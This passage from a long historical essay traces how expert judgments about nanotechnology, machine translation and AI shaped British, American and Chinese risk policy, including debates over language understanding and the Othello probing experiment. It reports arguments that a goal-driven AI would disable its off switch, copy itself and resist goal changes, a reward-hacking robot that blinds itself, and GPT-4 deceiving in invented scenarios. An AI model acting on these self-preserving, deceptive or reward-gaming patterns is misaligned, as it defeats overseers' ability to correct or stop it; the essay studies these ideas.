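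#### Mistake or correct call?

Later evidence mostly supports the Royal Society's priorities. In 2008 researchers in Britain reported that some long carbon nanotubes, which are thin tubes of carbon atoms, caused the same kind of inflammation in mice as asbestos fibers. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans. A widely reported 2004 study also found brain damage in fish exposed to Smalley's carbon molecules, but later work suggested that a solvent used to prepare them could explain such effects. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, self-copying or not.

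The shift was therefore sensible, but Smalley's argument about fingers, which most people connect with it, was not a good reason for it. A regulator in 2004 could put particles first without relying on that argument, because workers were already breathing them and toxicologists knew how to test them. It would have been a mistake to conclude that assemblers needed no further thought, and the National Research Council avoided it.

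Self-interest is also only a partial explanation. Scientists in the field had an obvious motive to dispel a frightening story that threatened their funding. But Smalley had also co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes, so the new attention to particles created work and expense for his business. Governments produced reports more readily than they funded research. In 2006 the United States spent only about 3% of its nanotechnology budget on research into health, safety and the environment.

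### What the cases share and where they differ

People repeatedly treated judgments about one version of a technology as judgments about the whole technology. Rutherford's calculations applied to proton accelerators, the reassuring evidence on gene splicing applied mainly to one weakened laboratory strain, and Smalley's first objections applied to a molecular assembler with fingers. Each judgment was at least partly right about the version it covered, but reporters and officials seldom mentioned these limits. Frisch and Peierls had to begin their memorandum by explaining that earlier arguments against a bomb did not cover pure uranium-235.

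The judgments differed, however. The physicists changed their minds about what was possible. The Asilomar organizers left weapons out because they wanted an agreement, though nobody there claimed that weapons were impossible. The nanotechnology panels never settled what was possible in the long run and ranked the risks mainly by how soon they would arrive. A danger can thus drop off the agenda even when all the scientists involved believe it is real.

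The nuclear case also comes closest to passing the tests for influence, because the estimate changed first, British and American officials then repeated it, and their priorities changed afterward. The war complicates even this case. For gene splicing, the scientists' role is clear because the guidelines closely followed the Asilomar proposals. The link is weakest for nanotechnology, where Congress, the academies and Smalley were all reacting to the same public alarm.

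Some errors were also easier to correct than others. Two physicists replaced the wrong question about uranium with the right one in only a few days. Rowe and Martin could test a feared accident in mice. But officials in 2004 could not have learned from any affordable experiment whether assemblers would exist in fifty years, and a military program like Biopreparat could stay hidden no matter how well biologists understood *E. coli*.

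## 1966 to 2019: experts tell governments that machine intelligence is far off

Governments asked scientists about the limits of AI long before they asked about its dangers. Advisers told the United States government in 1966 and the British government in 1973 that much of the research they had been asked to assess was not worth funding. In 2016, American advisers used a similar judgment, that general AI was decades away, to help the government decide which risks mattered.

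### Two verdicts about money

In the 1950s, American officials hoped that computers would translate Russian science into English. After funding this work for about a decade, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency wanted it reviewed, as Hutchins (1996) recounts. The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, led the committee, and two members had worked on machine translation.

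ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) made a mostly economic argument. The committee found no shortage of translators. One federal service had about 4,000 under contract and used around 300 in a typical month. An agency pays for a translation once, but a clumsy one slows every reader. The committee therefore concluded, according to the translation company Pangeanic, that human translation was cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers. It also wrote that nobody had yet produced an unaided machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". People could correct the machine's output, but the committee said it could not estimate the cost.

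The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already made a stronger claim in 1960, arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible because it required understanding. To translate "The box was in the pen," a translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and he thought nobody could ever give a machine all the knowledge of this kind that it would need. ALPAC said only, correctly, that such translation was not close. Bar-Hillel turned out to be wrong, and today's language models handle his sentence easily.

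ALPAC recommended more support for the scientific study of language by computer, but money for machine translation stayed scarce for years. Some of the decline came before the report. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's findings in Science, named only the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA among the few American institutions that still had projects.

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, had a similar decision to make about AI as a whole. It consulted James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill promised only to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He divided the field into three categories. Category A was automation for practical purposes, C was the use of computers to study the brain, and B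 was the attempt to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. According to the page *Lighthill report* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he considered B a failure and expected researchers to abandon it within 25 years.

His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, which is easy to see in chess. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks two turns ahead, one for each player, must consider 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions. Each further turn multiplies the number by 35. The table is based on a computer that examines a million positions per second, far more than any machine of the time could.

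| Turns ahead | Positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

Faster hardware helps surprisingly little. A computer a thousand times as fast could look less than two turns further ahead in the same time.

Programmers already knew how to avoid examining every position, however. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. If the program always considers the best moves first, the ten-turn search takes less than two minutes instead of 87 years. But the program then needs guidance about which moves are probably best. Lighthill thought this guidance had to come from people who knew the particular problem, so success at chess would not lead to general intelligence.

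Lighthill was right about the arithmetic, and for a while he was also right that programs needed human guidance. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using a great deal of human chess knowledge. But in 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned to play better than any human from the rules and games against itself, and Lighthill had not allowed for machines that could acquire their own guidance this way.

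Specialists objected at the time, and the council published the survey with replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). John McCarthy, a founder of the field, argued in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had missed the point of category B, which was to study intelligent problem solving as a science in its own right. The council nevertheless cut its support, and for the rest of the decade British AI research survived at only a few universities, mainly Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Lighthill's influence is hard to judge because, as the historian Jon Agar found in *What Is Science For?* (2020), the council had steered the supposedly independent survey from the start, so officials may have gotten roughly the advice they wanted.

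Governments used both verdicts to set budgets, not risk priorities. Pierce and Lighthill worried that governments would waste money on machines that did not work, and nobody had asked them what would happen if the machines worked too well. The British statistician I. J. Good had raised that question in 1965, when he described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines, but no government had an office responsible for answering it.

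### 2016: the same judgment, applied to risk

By 2016 AI could recognize speech and faces, and a DeepMind program had beaten one of the world's best Go players. That fall, two reports advised Americans on what to worry about.

The first was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project at Stanford University. Its 17 authors included Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had told his readers to relax about AI. Peter Stone of the University of Texas led the panel, which considered life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and left out military uses. The report found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own or was likely to do so soon. The panel expected that people would be able to use AI for harm, but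 thought AI systems were unlikely to choose to do harm themselves in the near term.

The panel took a deflationary view that differed from Searle's. It held that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. It doubted that machines had goals of their own and thought that current systems were narrow, but it did not argue that machines could never understand. Its statement that superhuman robots were probably not even possible went far beyond its evidence, a survey of city life up to 2030.

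The White House released the second report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 12, 2016. In it, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The Council reasoned that private-sector experts agreed general AI was at least decades away, and that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that working on current problems with security, privacy and safety, and funding some longer-term research, would also prepare the government for more extreme problems.

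The second reason has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know when general AI will arrive. But it works only if the government funds research on controlling very capable systems. Officials who believed the fears were baseless would have little reason to fund that research, so the two sets of policies would differ on whether to do it.

The first reason was weaker. In the letter that opened the report, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. But the council cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040. It left out that the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, and that respondents on average saw about a one-in-three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.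 The sample was small and included people already interested in general AI. Even so, the median respondent from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave a 10% chance by 2024, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036.

#### Who advised the White House, and what it put first

The White House held five public workshops with universities and professional groups between May and July 2016, and received 161 written comments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, reported that many speakers, especially at the first workshop, urged officials to concentrate on short-term concerns instead of general AI. Officials also heard from people worried about advanced AI, whose comments are discussed in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), and one workshop was about safety and control.

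The Stanford and White House reports agree mainly because both came out of the same research community. The Stanford study appeared only in September, after the workshops had ended, and the White House did not use the study's argument about goals. But the Stanford panel and the White House drew on some of the same people. Greg Hager, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, sat on the panel and had recently chaired the Computing Community Consortium, which helped to host the second workshop. He also co-wrote the consortium's announcement of the White House report, *White House OSTP Report* (Wright and Hager, 2016).

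President Barack Obama's remarks are better evidence of influence. In an interview that Wired published that October, he said that general AI was still a reasonably long way off, and that he had this impression from his top science advisers. He had told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and said they should worry more about hostile people breaking into computer systems. His advisers' estimate was one reason for him to put misuse ahead of loss of control, but he had another good one, because hackers had recently stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees.

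The recommendations in the White House report dealt mostly with ordinary government business, including open data, self-driving cars, drones, the AI workforce, jobs, fairness in criminal justice, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. The report also covered small-scale loss of control, quoting at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. The council also wanted officials to watch for signs that general AI was approaching, such as a single method doing work that had previously needed several.

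NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, went further in a companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan agreed that general AI was probably decades away, but it called for research on systems that might rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them during testing, check that they still pursued their designers' goals, and let them learn what people value. Officials who think general AI is distant therefore do not always ignore loss of control, but the passage was only one paragraph long and came with no budget.

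#### The dissenters

Many leading researchers had asked for such work in January 2015, in an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute. The signers included Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who would later disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. They could all sign because the letter was mild. In it, they praised the benefits of AI and asked for research to make sure AI systems "do what we want them to do". NITRD quoted the letter and cited a longer list of research priorities that Russell had written with two colleagues.

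Russell accepted the Stanford panel's statement that AI was not an imminent threat but questioned the panel's optimism, according to a press article reposted by gotcha!. In the same article, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, said it was controversial to claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the White House had made weak recommendations on transparency because it underestimated the technology.

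In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, a member of the Stanford panel, reported asking fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni took this to mean that experts did not see a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that he had asked about the date, not the danger. They were right, because a distant danger can still require early action. If superintelligence is 30 years away and researchers need 25 years to learn how to control it, the government must start within five years. Russell had also compared confident doubts about AI to Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine".

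Etzioni's side reasonably answered that early safety research might be wasted because nobody knew what general AI would look like. But that argument is about how much to spend and when, which the survey did not settle.

### Two British inquiries

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on the same day as the White House report. The committee thought it was too soon to set rules for the whole field, but wanted careful scrutiny of the ethical and legal questions to begin at once. It focused on skills, jobs, bias, privacy, accountability and how to check that systems work as intended. It also asked for a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for data science.

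In April 2018, a House of Lords committee published a much longer study, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* Its specialist adviser was Mateja Jamnik, a Cambridge computer scientist. The peers complained that AI in popular culture was far from the more mundane reality, and they dealt mainly with systems already in use. They proposed a code of five principles, the last being that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. They also asked the government to look into criminal misuse.

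The Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A weapon that chose and attacked its own targets without understanding an officer's purpose did not count. The peers found that this definition differed from other governments' and asked the ministry to change it, but the ministry declined. By requiring such a demanding form of understanding, the official definition narrowed what counted as a risk. This does not show that scientists were responsible, because the definition came from military doctrine and the ministry had its own reasons to avoid limiting its options.

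Britain also had several prominent people who worried about loss of control. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a member of the House of Lords, had co-founded a center at Cambridge to study risks to human survival, and Bostrom led a similar institute at Oxford. Neither inquiry made their concerns its priority. Access to politicians was evidently not enough to change that while most AI researchers considered the problem remote.

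### China's plan and the Beijing principles

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan focused mainly on economic and military competition. Its goals were to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030 and to gain a "first mover advantage". In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) interpret the pursuit of this advantage as a bet that AI will help build better AI, so that the leader's advantage keeps growing. If they are right, Chinese planners saw an economic opportunity in the same self-improvement that American planners had listed as a safety problem.

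The plan did discuss risks, including lost jobs, violations of privacy, and threats to social stability and international norms. It promised that AI would remain "safe, reliable and controllable", and China was to be able to assess and manage AI's safety by 2025. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" can mean that people can stop a machine, but officials also use it for technology that the state can supervise and that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The plan also recommended AI as a tool for keeping order, for example by tracking changes in the public mood. Its concrete penalties were for things people do, namely abusing data, invading privacy and behaving unethically.

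Scientists strongly influenced the plan. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had promoted a program he called "AI 2.0", which emphasized big data, autonomous systems and the combination of human and machine intelligence. Much of it went into the plan, and he then chaired the committee that advised the government on carrying it out. In October 2018 Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI. President Xi Jinping told the same meeting that China must study and prevent AI's potential risks. The scientists' influence is clear in the research agenda but harder to see in the language about risk, which resembles what the party says about many other technologies.

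The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 were more explicit about the distant future. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing, published them with leading universities and companies. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and the institute's head, Huang Tiejun, had already written about superintelligence. One of the 15 principles is that developers should make systems more robust and controllable. Another encourages continuous research on the potential risks of general AI and superintelligence. The White House had thought these risks should hardly affect current policy.

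A few weeks later an expert committee under the science ministry, led by the policy scholar Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published eight principles of its own. The committee dropped the word "superintelligence" but still called for continuing research on the risks of more advanced AI. Neither set of principles was binding, and neither assigned that research to any agency.

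## 2020 to 2022: the dispute over language models and China's first rules on algorithms

Between 2018 and 2020, three language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, overtook older programs on tests of reading and reasoning. Language models are neural networks that learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in huge amounts of text. Linguists and computer scientists, mostly in the West, began to argue about whether a program could learn to understand language this way. China wrote its first binding rules on algorithms in the same years, apparently for mostly unrelated reasons.

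### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much text it gets. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. Understanding, in their account, is working out the intent from the expression. Someone who says "it's freezing in here" may want a listener to close the window, and the window is not part of language. A language model is trained only on expressions, so Bender and Koller thought it had nothing from which to learn how they relate to intents.

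Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus can still pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it has no useful advice. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

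Searle assumed his Chinese room would give perfect answers, but Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their argument is more relevant to risk than his, because a machine that cannot cope with an unfamiliar emergency is unlikely to outwit the people in charge of it.

Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly, but this does not refute the strict argument, because Bender and Koller exempted systems that learn from more than form. They accepted that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, and that a model trained on computer code might learn from tests stored with the code that show the correct output for a given input. Most leading models now fall under these exemptions. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, many can process images, and developers train them on people's ratings of their answers.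 The strict claim may well be true, but it covers few of the systems that governments worry about.

The argument became famous a year later through *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, had lost her job in a dispute with the company over the paper.

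Most of the harms Bender, Gebru and colleagues listed happen because people read meaning into fluent text that nobody is accountable for. A model may repeat stereotypes from its training data, or extremists may use one to fill a message board with fake supporters. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The researchers also warned about energy use, cost and models that reveal private data, but they did not list loss of control over AI.

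The omission fits the hypothesis that people who deny machine understanding overlook this risk, but it is weak evidence. The language models of 2021 did little besides produce text, so a paper about their harms had no obvious reason to discuss machines that escape human control. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also wanted researchers to question whether to build ever larger models at all, which suggests they did not think a model without understanding must be harmless.

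### Two camps, and tests that could not settle the matter

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) surveyed the dispute. Some researchers thought that language models already understood many concepts and would understand more as they grew. Others thought the models had learned the form of language but had no experience or mental model of the world behind it. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt the sensation. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then led AI research at Meta, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained only on language would always fall far short of human intelligence, however long it was trained. In a 2022 poll, language researchers split almost evenly on whether such a system could ever understand language.

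High test scores did not settle whether language models understand what they read. In one test, for example, a program reads an argument that felons should be allowed to vote because nobody should lose full citizenship for stealing a car at 17, then chooses whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fits the argument. BERT did almost as well as people, but researchers noticed that words such as "not" often gave away the answer. When they rewrote the test to remove these clues, BERT's score fell to the level of random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer warned that larger models could exploit subtler clues that no human tester would notice.

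In their own view, people understand through concepts, which are compact mental models of what causes what. They compared this to the progress from Ptolemy's complicated epicycles to Newton's simple explanation of the planets' motion by gravity. They thought that language models in 2022 mostly lacked such concepts, but left open whether the models might be developing them. They also asked whether enormous collections of correlations could give a machine the same abilities as concepts would, or even amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. This matters to a government assessing risk, because a machine with the same abilities can do the same harm.

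### A network that learned the board

Mitchell and Krakauer asked for methods that would reveal what happens inside the models. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) provided a good one in *Emergent World Representations*, using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The legal moves therefore depend on the colors of discs across the board, and those colors change throughout the game.

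Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games of random but legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, without the board, the rules or the colors of the discs. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not just memorized games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

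They next looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They used a probe, a small separate program that tries to infer a fact from a network's internal activity, to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the network may not be using it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the internal activity until the probe indicated a different state for one square, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the network was using that information, its predictions should then fit the altered board. Measured against the altered board's legal moves, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it. For positions that can never occur in a real game,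 the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe to recover the board, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that a much simpler one works if it looks for "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models of different designs and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

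The experiment is a serious problem for one part of the parrot argument. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had written that a language model's text cannot rest on any model of the world, given how it learns. The Othello network learned in the same way and built a model of the board because this helped it predict moves efficiently. Still, a list of moves determines an Othello board completely, while even the whole internet leaves out much of the real world. The result also does not show that the network has communicative intents. Keller and Eisenmann describe evidence that large models trained on ordinary text also contain circuits for reasoning in several steps, so the effect is not confined to games. However, researchers can explain only a small part of what these models do.

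### Does loss of control require understanding?

Before any of these models existed, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, assumes only that the system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Suppose the robot expects to win 50 more games if it stays on, and disabling its off switch would take as long as winning two. It can then expect 48 wins if it disables the switch, and none if someone turns it off. It therefore has reason to disable the switch even if it doesn't fear death or hate anyone. By the same reasoning, it has grounds to acquire more computers, copy itself and stop people from changing its goal, since a robot that no longer aimed to win at chess would win fewer games.

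Omohundro expected advanced systems to become more consistent in pursuing their goals. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste its resources travelling in circles forever. A system able to inspect and improve itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to object to these arguments.

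The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defined intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that some intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, help with nearly all final goals. Bostrom avoided calling these steps drives, noting that people have no drive to fill out tax returns but do it because failing to would interfere with other things they want. He also allowed for machines so alien that they have nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

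Stuart Russell brought the argument to a larger audience with his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. In the IEEE Spectrum article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he called "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common answer he heard from AI researchers. Russell argued that the switch would be an obstacle to a capable machine with a fixed goal, so he wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want.

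Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner inspect the plan and switch it off when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A machine designed to serve the owner's interests should therefore let the owner switch it off. The advantage disappears if the machine puts the chance that its plan is good at 100%, or if the owner cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. Russell's solution also requires a machine to learn what people value, which arguably takes more understanding than causing the problem does.

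Russell did not think that machines already understood language, but in February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council (2020) that he expected the field to achieve this during the coming decade. He was already warning about loss of control, so a scientist can doubt how much present machines understand and still worry about future ones.

#### What a machine would need

Critics reasonably object that AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but has never tried to protect its off switch, because it models only positions on the board, not the switch or the people near it. The Othello network has the same limitation. Omohundro recognized that his argument required a system with some ability to predict the effects of its actions, but predicting the next chess position is very far from predicting what a suspicious engineer will do.

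Goals are another weak point in Bostrom's argument. It relies on the possibility of final goals that are stable and override everything else, as the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions noted in 2014. The language models of 2022 had no such goals. A model could write as a helpful librarian in one conversation and a pirate in the next, and its task ended with the conversation. However, a goal can do damage without being permanent, and companies have good commercial reasons to build systems that stick to long tasks.

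Even sympathetic researchers thought the argument needed more work. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found it "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and tried to formalize it mathematically. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) considered four objections, including one based on the messiness of human goals. He concluded that they justified caution but were far from conclusive.

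Humans could therefore lose control of a system that lacks both consciousness and the communicative intents that Bender and Koller had in mind. The system would need to be able to predict the consequences of its actions in the real world, including how people will respond, and to keep to a goal when circumstances change. A scientist who denies that machines have these abilities gives officials a relevant reason to worry less, at least for now.

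Both sides make predictions that researchers can test. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, capable systems with harmless tasks should sometimes interfere with attempts to stop them, without anyone suggesting it. They should do this in unfamiliar settings and, unless developers prevent it, more often as they get better at planning. If the critics are right, systems' plans should fail when tasks get longer or the surroundings change. Apparent resistance to shutdown should also vanish after small changes in wording, as GPT-3.5's success at the popcorn puzzle did when the bag became transparent. The critics would need to find such failures in each new generation of systems, because failures in one generation are little evidence about the next.

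Researchers had little evidence of either kind in 2022, when language models mostly answered questions. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Hagendorff found in 2024 that GPT-4 could use deception in invented situations, such as one involving a burglar. Deceiving someone on purpose requires some way of tracking what that person believes. The experiment showed that the model could do this in a story, but not that it would try to deceive its developers.

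The British government had already said in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, though most of the strategy was about investment, skills and the economy. The strategy came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when language researchers were still evenly divided about whether language models could understand language.

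### Zhang Bo and Huang Tiejun

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped found the study of AI in China in the 1970s. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he divides the field's history into three generations. The first consisted of rigid programs that followed rules written by experts and could do little. The second learns from data and includes today's neural networks. Zhang considers it unreliable, hard to explain and hard to control. He wants a third generation to combine expert knowledge with learning from data.

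His complaint about neural networks has a solid basis. Colleagues at Tsinghua had shown that changes to an image that people would hardly notice could make a network mistake a photograph of the Alps for a dog. A network that makes this mistake does not recognize mountains the way people do.

At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2022, Zhang drew an unusual conclusion from such weaknesses. He said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots were about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons but considered fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake videos and recordings) already a serious problem. He recommended laws and public pressure against deliberate misuse, and thorough testing and supervision to prevent accidents.

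The hypothesis predicts that a scientist with a low opinion of AI will worry about misuse and neglect control. Zhang is a partial exception, because he thought AI's flaws made it hard to control. But by "lost control" he meant something much milder than the standard definition of loss of control. A network that confuses a mountain with a dog is unreliable, but people can still turn it off. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in emphasizing their flaws.

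He has also warned about the stronger version, saying that machines more intelligent than people would escape human control and that AI with "subjective consciousness" could be catastrophic. Logogram suggests he probably means by that phrase a system with lasting goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan. An official could easily take the phrase literally and conclude, like Searle, that a machine without inner experience poses no such threat.

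Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expected much more of machines. In a 2015 essay he argued that nothing fundamental prevented engineers from building a "superbrain" that matched or surpassed the human one. They could copy the brain's structure in faster hardware, and the machine could then run without rest and improve itself. He admitted that people might meet "angels or devils", but he was mostly hopeful because he expected such a mind to be less narrow than a human one.

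By 2021 he, Gao Wen (the scientist who had lectured the Politburo) and five others had written a paper on technical countermeasures against the risks of general AI. They warned of an intelligence explosion like the one I. J. Good had described in 1965. They wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They traced the risks to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Their proposed countermeasures included research on how models work, methods for keeping them under control, and technical standards.

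Logogram finds the paper confused in places. Its authors recommend building general AI on methods for learning how to learn, which they expect to make it easier to interpret and to give it a humanlike consciousness, but elsewhere they treat consciousness as a source of danger. They also propose using evolutionary algorithms to give a machine human values, then call this extremely difficult. The paper is still strong evidence that loss of control was a respectable subject among elite Chinese scientists before ChatGPT. Gao and Huang had excellent access to officials and did not think that machines were permanently limited.

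### The rules China made

Scholars wrote the first official Chinese text to clearly state the concern about human control of AI. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee, led by Xue Lan, published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. One of its six basic norms was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". People were to keep the right to refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction and halt a system at any time. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) calls the norms the first hint that concerns about advanced AI were entering Chinese policy. But they came from a single ministry and were not binding.

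The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies issued the binding rules in December 2021. The rules covered recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in news, video and shopping apps, and mainly concerned content. Companies had to promote "mainstream values" and prevent the spread of illegal information. If an algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its operator had to register it with the CAC and assess its security. Other provisions protected individuals. Users could turn off personalized recommendations, shops could not use algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices, and delivery companies had to consider their drivers' rights when assigning orders.

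Russell had used the same technology to explain the control problem. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he argued that many current problems with AI come from systems that optimize one easily described quantity instead of everything people care about. An app that maximizes clicks may make its users angrier because angry people click more. The CAC addressed some of the same effects, including addiction, by telling companies what their algorithms should promote. It did not ask whether more capable systems might pursue such quantities in ways companies could no longer stop.

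Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, followed on November 25, 2022. They prohibited fake news and required companies to verify users' identities, label realistic synthetic material and obtain consent before altering a person's face or voice. The rules thus combined content control with measures against misuse such as fraud. They also covered programs that write text or answer questions, which meant China had regulated chatbots five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC could regulate these programs without any theory of machine understanding, because a false rumor affects readers the same way whether or not the program that wrote it understands anything.

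Both sets of rules required safety evaluations, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. According to Sheehan, the evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or violated citizens' economic or social rights. They did not test whether people could lose control of a system.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | The website of People's Daily, the party's newspaper, attacks the recommendation algorithm of the news app Toutiao |
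| November 2019 | The CAC and two other agencies require labels on AI-generated audio and video |
| September 2021 | The science ministry's committee publishes its ethical norms |
| December 2021 | The CAC issues its rules on recommendation algorithms |
| January 2022 | The CAC publishes a draft of its deep synthesis rules |
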